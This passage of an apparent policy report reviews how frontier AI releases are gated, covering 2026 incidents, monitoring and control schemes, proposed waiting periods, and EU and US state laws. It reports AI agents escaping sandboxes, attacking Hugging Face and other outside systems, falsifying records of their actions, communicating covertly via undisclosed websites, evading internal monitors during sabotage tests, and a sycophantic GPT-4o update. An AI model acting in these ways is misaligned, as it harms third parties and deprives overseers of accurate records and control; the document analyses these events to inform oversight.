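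About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a gate at public release would not have applied to the model that did most of the damage. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified the record of some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases they found were small experiments, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden cases. A developer that relies on such records to decide whether a model is safe needs to keep a copy that the model can't alter.

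The investigators did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate, so there is only OpenAI's word that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI also believes that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the attack. In later experiments, giving a model the instructions and harness used in ChatGPT reduced its tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold in some cases.

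These claims are plausible, but OpenAI tested them after it knew what had happened, using monitors it had improved with that knowledge. The results therefore don't show how well the same safeguards would detect an unfamiliar attack, though they do support leaving monitors on during capability tests. Testers have much less reason to switch off a monitor than a classifier, because a monitor can alert staff without blocking the task.

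### Other tests that went out of bounds

Other developers had similar problems that summer. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. It disclosed a fourth case on 9 September, according to *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. A Meta model under development also got online and hacked an outside system. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu, attributes this to an independent testing company's mistake in setting up the test.

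On 4 August, OpenAI described two outside tests in which its models had exceeded their limits. In one, the UK's AI Security Institute had given agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a real attacker would. It told them which networks they could attack but not how they could use the internet. The institute found 19 out-of-bounds actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, and another developer's models took the rest. Sol registered accounts with outside companies and used a login token that another agent had left exposed. The institute noticed unusual data transfers three days after the test began and contained the activity within about an hour.

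Irregular ran the other test and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected. The fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real one, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

Irregular's case shows why isolation will still be necessary even if models behave better. A model that follows its instructions perfectly can still attack a real company if it has been told that the company is imaginary. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and when a tester must stop.

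Outsiders may not hear about failures that happen before release unless the developer reports them. Reuters found that OpenAI's agents had also used more than ten undisclosed websites to communicate without permission, and had taken over a German website in the spring. OpenAI officials had known about the German site for weeks without disclosing what happened.

### Before staff can use a model

After the attack, OpenAI introduced stricter rules for training and testing. It tightened them again in August when it found that Astra might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI now requires "blocking" alignment evaluations, which test whether a model stays within its instructions and respects restrictions. Astra had to undergo these evaluations before most staff could use it as a coding agent. OpenAI's head of global affairs calls this step mandatory in an essay that also asks governments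 for shared standards on when companies should slow or stop development (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

This rule applies to a specific step and requires a particular kind of evidence. OpenAI runs and judges the evaluation itself, but its account of Astra's internal use doesn't give a pass mark or identify who approves the result, so outsiders can't tell how strict the gate is.

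Even a model that passes doesn't go to everyone at once. OpenAI restricted access to Astra at first, then made it more widely available inside the company. The long-running model that posted to GitHub shows why this helps. It had passed through the existing tests, and staff found its faults during limited use. A restricted period works only if someone examines what happens and can cancel the wider rollout. OpenAI paused access to that earlier model, which is better evidence that it would act on a problem than a written promise to do so.

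Monitoring then continues for as long as staff use the model. In the system OpenAI described in August, simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, its safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to stop the work.

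The 30-minute rule corrects a fault that contributed to the July attack, when staff investigated an alert but let the run continue. Under the new rule, doubt is a reason to stop the run. Even if everyone meets the targets, up to an hour could still pass between the first suspicious act and the pause. That would have been fast enough to stop an attack that took days to develop, but the long-running model took only an hour to get out of its sandbox. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

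Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models it covers. It applies to all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, it covers every use with tools. But Astra could sometimes evade the internal monitors when OpenAI told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, so the absence of alerts doesn't prove that nothing is wrong.

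### Pausing and restarting training

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers, then decided separately when each kind of work could resume. During the two-week pause in reinforcement learning that it announced in August, the company strengthened its isolation and attacked its own research systems to look for weaknesses. Safety research was among the first work it moved to the more secure systems.

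OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements, but kept some smaller experiments on hold. The company wrote the requirements and decided that it had met them. Its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee reviewed the wider response to the attack. OpenAI has not said whether either body had to approve the restart.

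Anthropic held at the time that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might make such a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That was hard to accept because the company had just reported three break-ins by its own models, even if those happened under test conditions that its usual guardrails didn't cover.

The new controls didn't keep every OpenAI model offline either. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past the restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Before anything comparable to the July attack occurred, OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models.

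By November, OpenAI had concluded that it should train its most advanced models without live internet access. It now has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the research systems or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This should find weaknesses faster than human testers could, provided the models report everything they find.

### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues for a more formal gate. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. Ideally, these would be full safety cases, a goal the company calls an "aspirational north star". It admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody has seen before.

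A safety case for training has to support a different claim from one for release, because the developer can't test a finished model that doesn't exist yet. The developer can argue that if the model misbehaved, isolation would contain it and monitors would catch it in time to prevent serious harm. As training continues, the developer can add evidence about how the model behaves. OpenAI's guidelines accordingly cover technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigations.

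A safety case approved once, on the first day of training, would soon be out of date, because training changes both what a model can do and what it tends to do. In the July attack, for example, the probing of infrastructure increased during training. A useful safety case would therefore specify when staff must check the model again and which results would stop the run.

OpenAI was still writing the framework in September, but by November it said it had introduced a safety case process. The company both prepares the case and decides whether to continue. METR's work on OpenAI's largest training run should provide some independent evidence, but METR can't stop the run.

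OpenAI also proposed a similar rule for the whole industry. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models crossed each of a series of agreed limits. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI left open where the first limit should be and what would count as passing the check.

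### A fixed waiting period

A simpler proposal, from November 2026, would make developers wait. When a developer finished a version of a model, it would file the version's fingerprint with an auditor. For a set number of days, it could use that version only for safety testing, so its engineers couldn't write code with it and its customers couldn't use it.

A fingerprint of this kind is a short string of characters that a program calculates from the model's weights. Changing even one weight changes the string, and nobody can reconstruct the model from the string. The auditor therefore doesn't need a copy of the weights, which a thief might steal. If the developer files a fingerprint on 1 March and the wait is 28 days, staff could start using the model on 29 March. An auditor could then calculate the fingerprint of the version in use and check that it matches one filed at least 28 days earlier.

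A guaranteed 28-day period is attractive because everyone can agree on whether 28 days have passed, while they may disagree about whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. It would also help assessors who get too little time, as Apollo did with Astra. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* notes that, under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks. AEF-1, the assessors' own standard, gives a similar figure for substantially new systems. Twenty business days is about four weeks, roughly how long METR had access to GPT-5 before its release.

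Four weeks may still be too short to find some problems. OpenAI's agents left their first note on the message board on 12 May. The company didn't connect its models to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, 69 days later. Better monitoring would have shortened that time, so the right number of days depends on how closely the developer monitors the model.

It is also unclear what counts as a new version. Developers adjust models constantly, and every change to the weights produces a new fingerprint. If each fix restarts a 28-day wait, a model retrained to fix one fault on day 20 and another on day 40 isn't available until day 68. Developers would then have a reason to leave small faults unfixed. If small changes don't restart the wait, someone has to decide which changes are small, and even a short burst of training can remove a model's refusals. A fingerprint also doesn't cover the harness,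 tools or classifiers, although changing any of these can make the same weights more dangerous.

The hardest question is whether further training counts as use. If it does, a developer would have to pause training every time it saved a version of the model, which could make training impractically slow. If it doesn't, the wait wouldn't address misbehaviour during training, which is when OpenAI's agents first began leaving messages for one another. The developer could also keep improving the next version while the current one is on hold.

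*Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back a public release unless the developer also delays development and internal use. Otherwise, the developer may have much more powerful AI than outsiders have seen, and can use it to build the next model. A waiting period that covers staff as well as customers avoids part of this problem, but avoids the rest only if it also limits further training.

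A more basic objection is that a waiting period might not prevent incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which happened during safety testing, the one use that the proposal allows. The wait might also encourage developers to fit more cyber tests with safeguards off into a short period. Developers would need strong isolation and monitoring from the first day, so a waiting period could supplement the other gates but not replace them.

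Enforcement would also be difficult. A matching fingerprint shows that a version existed on a certain date, but not what the developer did with it after that. To check, the auditor would need records of what ran on the developer's computers and a way to find versions the developer never filed. An assessor with access like METR's at Anthropic might be able to do this. The auditor would also need to know what counts as "safety testing". Asking a model to find flaws in the company's own software could be a test of its hacking ability, ordinary engineering work, or both.

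Another objection is that a company that waits alone may fall behind one that doesn't. A common rule would reduce that disadvantage, but only among the companies that follow it. Unless the rule also sets a standard that the test results must meet, a developer could find a serious fault on the first day, do nothing about it, and start using the model when the wait ends.

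## What the law requires and who enforces it

The European Union and three American states have passed laws on how developers test and release their most capable AI models. None of these laws requires developers to get a regulator's approval before release. In the EU, a regulator can challenge a developer's judgement that its safeguards are good enough. The state laws mostly require developers to publish their own rules, follow them and be honest about them.

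| | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | California: Transparency in Frontier AI Act | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Must developers test safeguards before release? | Yes, for models with "systemic risk" | Only as far as their own frameworks promise | As in California | As in California |
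| To what standard? | The remaining risk must be acceptable, by criteria the developer has to justify | The developer's own | The developer's own | The developer's own |
| Who tests? | The developer and, with two exceptions, independent evaluators | Whoever the developer chooses | Whoever the developer chooses | Whoever the developer chooses, but an outside auditor checks compliance every year |
| Who sees the result? | The EU's AI Office gets a full report | The public gets a summary | The public gets a summary | The public gets a summary and a redacted audit report |
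| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### The European Union

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk". By default, these include any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers have to evaluate these models, including by attacking them, and then assess and reduce the serious risks they could pose. The Act doesn't specify how many attacks a safeguard should withstand or who should carry them out.

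Most of the detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. The European Commission says the Code's safety and security chapter, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. In a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting call the Code a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign it must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that it does. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may also shape what people outside Europe expect of developers.

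Under the Code, a developer decides how much risk is acceptable, allows a margin for error, and goes ahead only if the remaining risk is within that limit. The developer must justify its criteria to a regulator, which can reject them.

The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model. According to an encyclopedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can skip this step if it shows that the model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

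Both exceptions make sense, but they could let developers skip many outside tests. Suppose a developer counts a model as similarly safe if it is no more than 5% riskier than the last one. After five such models in a row, the risk could be 28% higher without any outside test. Comparing every model with the last one that outsiders fully tested would prevent this. The other exception may apply often, because few people have the skills to attack these systems. A developer could also make an evaluator harder to find by offering too little time or insisting on control over publication.

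According to the law firm BCLP, signatories have to send a report on a model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, before putting the model on the market. But they don't have to wait for an answer before releasing it. If the report arrives the day before a launch, the office has little chance of finding a flaw in time. Signatories must also report serious incidents, within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and within five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

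The Commission has more power after a release. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn, which could cost a developer more than a fine.

### California and New York

California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Its main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), the full text of the law, requires such a developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects. These include its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and how it reviews the safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.

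The law sets no minimum for any of these. A developer that uses no outside assessors must disclose this when it releases a model, but going without them breaks the law only if the developer committed to using them in its framework. A developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results before or at release, and a system card is enough. OpenAI met this deadline by publishing Astra's system card on the day of release.

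A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined, so it has a reason to promise little. Suppose one company promises 500 hours of expert attacks on its safeguards before every release, but carries out only 400. It could be fined up to $1 million for breaking its framework. A competitor that promises "appropriate testing" and carries out 50 hours has probably complied. Publishing the frameworks weakens this incentive somewhat, because customers and researchers can compare them and criticise the vague one.

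The rule for changing a framework also leaves a gap, because a developer has 30 days to publish and explain an important change. It could apparently relax a requirement, release a model under the new version, and disclose the change weeks later. It couldn't make misleading statements about its compliance in the meantime.

The developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company, normally every three months. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons, certain crimes the model commits without human supervision, or the model's escape from human control.

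Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the definition is narrow. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is not known to have injured anyone, and it doesn't appear to have caused anything like $1 billion of damage. It might still count, because the definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law exempts tests designed to bring out such deception. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, so the exemption may not apply, though lawyers could dispute this. The public might not learn whether the attack counted, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

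California's legislature had considered a stricter law. One draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, a delay meant to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A later analysis by the California Legislature lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and made the assessments of internal use confidential. The law firm Steptoe also describes the final law as narrower than the first proposals.

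New York's law closely follows California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework on the same ten subjects, but the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes another important difference, which is that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make further rules. Depending on how the office uses that power, New York could require much more specific information than California.

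New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a covered model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the office's costs. The statement only has to identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contacts, so a company could meet this licence-like requirement even if its model had no working safeguards.

### Safety standards and published promises

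These laws would apply differently to GPT-6 Astra if a regulator thought OpenAI's safeguards were too weak for a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The European Commission could examine OpenAI's reasoning, test the model, and order stronger safeguards, even if OpenAI had followed its own procedure. California's attorney general, the only person who can sue for the penalty, would have to show that OpenAI had broken its framework, misled people, or failed to file a document or report an incident.

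The EU therefore enforces a safety standard, though a vague one, and the three states enforce a developer's promises along with duties to publish and report. Enforcing promises is useful because, before these laws, a company could publish a safety policy, ignore it and face little more than criticism. This approach also lets developers improve their methods without waiting for a legislature. But it leaves the company to make the most important choice, which is how much risk the public has to accept.

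The fines differ even more than the standards. In California, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered by the main duties, which would have revenue just over $500 million. In the EU, a company with €10 billion in revenue could be fined up to €300 million. If delaying a launch by a month would cost a developer $50 million, even a guaranteed $1 million fine would give it almost no financial reason to wait, though bad publicity, lawsuits and lost customers might.

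### How OpenAI turned these duties into procedure

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, is both the framework California requires and the public summary of the framework OpenAI keeps for the EU. OpenAI's main American operating company is responsible for complying with California's law, and its Irish subsidiary is responsible in the EU.

The framework sorts dangerous abilities into three tiers. At the top tier for cyberattacks, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. This tier closely matches the Critical level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

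Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests with score thresholds set in advance. A low score can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high one doesn't establish that the model has it. OpenAI therefore also considers other evidence, such as expert red-teaming and how sound the tests were. It then makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If it can't rule out that a model has reached a new tier, it may treat the model as if it had.

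There is a good argument for using judgement here, because a rule based only on Irregular's tests could have put Astra in too low a tier. But this flexibility makes the promise hard to enforce. If a model exceeded a warning score and OpenAI still placed it in a lower tier, the attorney general would have to show more than the high score, because the framework did not commit OpenAI to following the score.

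If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion. An auditor could check whether this record existed before the launch and whether OpenAI reconsidered when one of those changes occurred, which is easier than deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

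The framework commits OpenAI to less outside testing than the Code does. Under the framework, OpenAI "may" consult experts or have independent evaluators attack its safeguards, whereas the Code requires outside evaluation unless an exception applies. The fuller EU version may contain a firmer commitment. California holds OpenAI to the public framework, which makes outside testing optional, so it would be hard to show there that OpenAI broke a commitment by skipping it.

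The EU's rules also cover harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election. OpenAI has no tiers for this risk and calls its approach exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release often works better than testing a model beforehand. This is plausible, because an influence campaign depends on how many people use the model and what they do with its answers. But under this approach, no clear test result would stop a release because of manipulation risk.

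After release, OpenAI decides at least every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. It doesn't consider an update necessary if a model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable one within a month. The last exception saves work on a model that will soon be outdated, but customers may keep using it long after its successor appears.

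OpenAI also kept its Preparedness Framework as a separate document. It contains some of the company's strongest promises, including a promise to stop developing a model at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Because OpenAI identifies a different document as its framework under California's law, it might argue that the law doesn't penalize breaking a promise found only in the Preparedness Framework. The attorney general could answer that OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices. Even if OpenAI won that argument, the law would still forbid it to mislead people about how it manages catastrophic risk.

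### Audits in Illinois

The law firm Akerman points out that California and New York have no clear way to verify that a developer follows its framework. Illinois passed a law to fix this, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, notes that the Illinois law otherwise largely copies those of California and New York.

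From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year. The auditor must have access to technical experts in AI safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must provide everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its public documents, but it can make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking.

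The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any important failures, and assesses its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy, and the Act doesn't clearly entitle them to more. This is a surprising weakness, since the officials who enforce the law may need the passages a developer most wants to withhold.

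An audit would make it much harder to claim compliance falsely. If OpenAI promised in its framework to write a justification for each release, an auditor could ask for every one and check the dates. But the auditor doesn't decide whether the justification was correct, and a developer with a weak framework could pass every year by following it.

The audits also come too late to block a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later, on 17 November, so a yearly audit could easily start after both launches. A bad report doesn't by itself stop a release or lead to a fine, although the attorney general could use it as evidence that the developer broke its framework.

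### California's voluntary verifiers

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on outside assessment of AI. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets up a system for organisations that assess whether AI models comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes the SB 813 system as voluntary. SB 813 takes effect in January 2027, and California has until 1 January 2028 to certify the first organisations.

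Certification could help a company or a court distinguish a competent assessor from a consultant who merely offers reassurance. It could also give Illinois's auditors a recognised set of qualifications to aim for. SB 813 improves the supply of assessments, but it does not require developers to get one.

Assessments can also be too expensive for an independent organisation. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the senator's website, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR analysed the evidence with a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. This doesn't show that the findings were wrong, but it does show how much an assessor may depend on the company it is investigating. A useful certification rule would cover such help as well as fees and shares.

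An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). In the senator's account of the final law, the Government Operations Agency instead runs the system and convenes working groups to help identify standards. California will therefore have people qualified to check models before it has decided which standards the models should meet.

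### Enforcement so far

By December 2026, there was little enforcement to assess. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. The Commission had held its powers over general-purpose models for four months, and California's law had been in force for less than a year. No fine or order to withdraw a model appears to have become public under either the Commission's powers or California's law.

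The Commission can begin with a request for information, and it can fine a developer that gives false or incomplete answers. A request doesn't mean the Commission has found a breach, but it can still be useful because the developer has to explain its reasoning to a regulator that can act on it. If the Commission keeps the exchange confidential, outsiders can't tell whether it is examining a release closely or just collecting documents.

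The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. The agency enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, so it could act against a company that misled customers about its safeguards. That would be another way to hold a company to its own statements, but it wouldn't give the agency a general power to approve models.

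In California, even active enforcement could be hard to see. The state's first yearly report on safety incidents, due in January 2027, will combine incidents and leave out names. A lawsuit by the attorney general would be public, but talks that led a developer to change its practices might not be. The lack of known fines is therefore weak evidence that developers are complying or that regulators are doing nothing.

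### The White House accord and technical standards

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on the most advanced AI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board oversight committee. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no fine for companies that ignore it and doesn't require an auditor's approval before a release.

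A public commitment could still have indirect effects. A company that falsely claimed to have kept its commitments might violate California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the federal ban on deceptive practices. Investors and employees can also hold a company to a public promise. But these effects depend on how specific the promise is, and a promise of "internal controls" could refer to almost any set of procedures.

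OpenAI's governance framework draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and on a risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both are voluntary, and both help a company assign responsibility, keep records and review its decisions. Neither includes a pass mark for a safeguard against biological weapons, so a company could manage its testing well and still choose a pass mark that is too low.

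A voluntary standard can become binding if a law or a company's own framework relies on it. California requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards. If a developer promised to follow AEF-1, the assessors' standard for independence and access, it could be fined for breaking that promise. In the EU, a developer that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act the standard covers. Whoever writes such a standard will therefore considerably influence what "acceptable" risk means in practice.

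MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI supports the three similar state laws as the basis for a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". Similar laws are cheaper to follow than 50 different ones, and these three created duties that Congress had not. But states that copy a law also copy its gaps. If every state adopts California's model, every state will hold developers to promises the developers wrote themselves.

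### Should governments license releases?

Under a licensing system, a developer would need a public authority's approval before releasing a sufficiently dangerous model. Newman and colleagues point out that food and drug makers can't be the sole judges of their products' safety. A licence would apply the same principle to AI by taking the final decision away from the company that profits from the launch.

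Another reason to favour licensing is that fines come after a violation, when the harm may already be done. California counts more than $1 billion of damage as catastrophic, but its maximum fine for a violation is $1 million. Requiring all developers to have a licence would also protect a cautious developer from losing customers to one that tests less, at least within the country that imposes the requirement.

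The main difficulty with licensing is that nobody has agreed what a model must do to pass. In the invented cyberattack example, reasonable changes to three guesses changed the estimate of expected harm from $370,000 to $270 million a year. A licensing authority would have to choose among such estimates and defend its choice in court. It might approve a dangerous model because the paperwork looked complete, and the public would probably trust a government licence more than a company's system card.

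Supporters can fairly reply that a company deciding alone faces the same uncertainty. OpenAI had to make the same judgement about Astra, with less obligation to explain it than an authority would have. An authority could also start with a narrow question, such as whether independent attackers defeated the safeguards within a stated number of hours, and add more questions as the methods improve.

Licensing could also slow useful releases. A 90-day review would have taken longer than the 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some updates fix safety problems, so a delay could leave customers with the less safe version. The authority would need a quick route for fixes and would have to stop developers from using it to release major new abilities. The authority would also compete with AI companies for the few people who can do the reviews.

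Opponents also worry that a government could use licensing to delay a company it disliked, approve a favoured one, or protect large developers from smaller competitors that can't afford the process. Requiring licences only for models above a high threshold of danger would spare most small companies. Published reasons, deadlines and a right of appeal would make political abuse harder, though they wouldn't prevent it.

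A release licence would also miss harm that happens before release, such as the attack on Hugging Face. If public release required a licence but internal use didn't, developers would have an incentive to use their strongest models privately for longer. An effective system would need to cover large-scale internal use and perhaps further training, which would make it much more intrusive.

A middle course between licensing and the present rules would require a developer to send its safety argument and test results to a regulator, then wait a fixed time before release. The developer could go ahead if the regulator didn't object. The EU already has most of what this would need, since the AI Office receives a report before a model reaches the market and the Commission can restrict its sale. A wait of 20 business days would give officials time to question weak evidence before anyone could misuse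 the model. They would still need a better definition of acceptable risk, but they could reject the clearest failures while experts worked on one.

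## How gates are skipped, weakened or overruled

The EU's AI Act and the American state laws don't require developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model, so a gate usually works only if the company that wrote it follows it. In the documented failures, a company described a release in a way that put it outside the rule, went ahead with late or incomplete evidence, overruled bad results, lowered the standard, or disputed what the rule required.

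### When a release is called a preview

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Fortune reported that critics saw this as a breach of commitments Google had made at a meeting called by the Biden administration in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, about three weeks after the launch. In it, Google promised a detailed technical report, but only after the 2.5 series became "generally available", and it kept to that plan when it updated the card on 9 May. Because Google called the model a preview, the full report wasn't due yet, even though people were already using the model.

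A Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had broken its commitments "inaccurate", according to Fortune. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, described the six-page card as "meager". The criticism continued into August, when 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of violating the 2024 commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

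Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before launch, and there is no evidence that it hadn't. The failure was in what it published, and the delay in publishing mattered more than it would have for a weaker model because a preview version had crossed Google's own warning threshold for cyberattacks.

A company may have good reason to offer a preview, such as letting a few hundred customers find faults before everyone else gets the model. But a preview that anyone can open carries much the same risk of misuse as a finished product. A publication rule that applies once the first outsiders get access would be much harder to avoid than one that applies at "general availability".

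OpenAI's 2025 framework covers incremental updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant" increases in capability. Fully reviewing every small change would waste effort, but someone has to test an update to find out whether it brought such an increase. If the company skips the test because the update looks minor, it may never learn that the framework applied.

### Short tests and unchecked repairs

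In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days (covered in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025, and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023, but by April 2025 they sometimes had less than a week with a new model. One current tester called the change "reckless". Some researchers at the company said it no longer rigorously tested models for risks such as helping to create biological weapons.

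OpenAI answered questions about the report by pointing to its new Preparedness Framework, which it published a few days later. In it, OpenAI argues that models now improve more often, sometimes without much new training, so it needs automated tests that can keep up, along with occasional slower, deeper studies.

These press accounts rely on unnamed sources and don't link the shorter tests to a particular release that caused harm. A shorter test period can also include just as much testing if more people do it. Red teams later spent 3,526 hours on the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI programming model, and fifty people working full time could do that in under two weeks. But hiring more testers doesn't shorten a laboratory study or give engineers more time to fix the problems testers find.

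A company can fit long tests into a short schedule by starting before the final model exists. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the red teams attacked a monitor that blocks dangerous hacking requests and answers, but it was attached to earlier models at the time. OpenAI also changed the monitor's configuration a few times during the tests. It thought a newer model could change some results, "but likely not significantly", which is plausible because the monitor was the main thing under test. Even so, these tests are weaker evidence than an attack on the finished product would have been.

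GPT-5.5 is a clearer case of missing evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards. According to the system card, OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but the institute couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version it was given had a configuration problem, and OpenAI released the model anyway. OpenAI's later advice to evaluators doesn't explain what happened after the jailbreak was found.

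The company had also run tests with outside red teams, and it reported that the final safeguards blocked every serious cyber jailbreak those teams had found and confirmed. But the experts who had broken the safeguards most thoroughly never got to try the repaired version. They had needed only six hours to develop their attack, so rerunning it on a correctly configured copy would probably not have delayed the launch by much, though looking for a new way around the repair could have taken longer.

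In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing this, since few outsiders would otherwise have known. A company's own retest is much better than none, but it leaves the people who made the fix to judge whether it works.

### Testers' doubts and favourable numbers

In the best-documented case of a company overruling its testers, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

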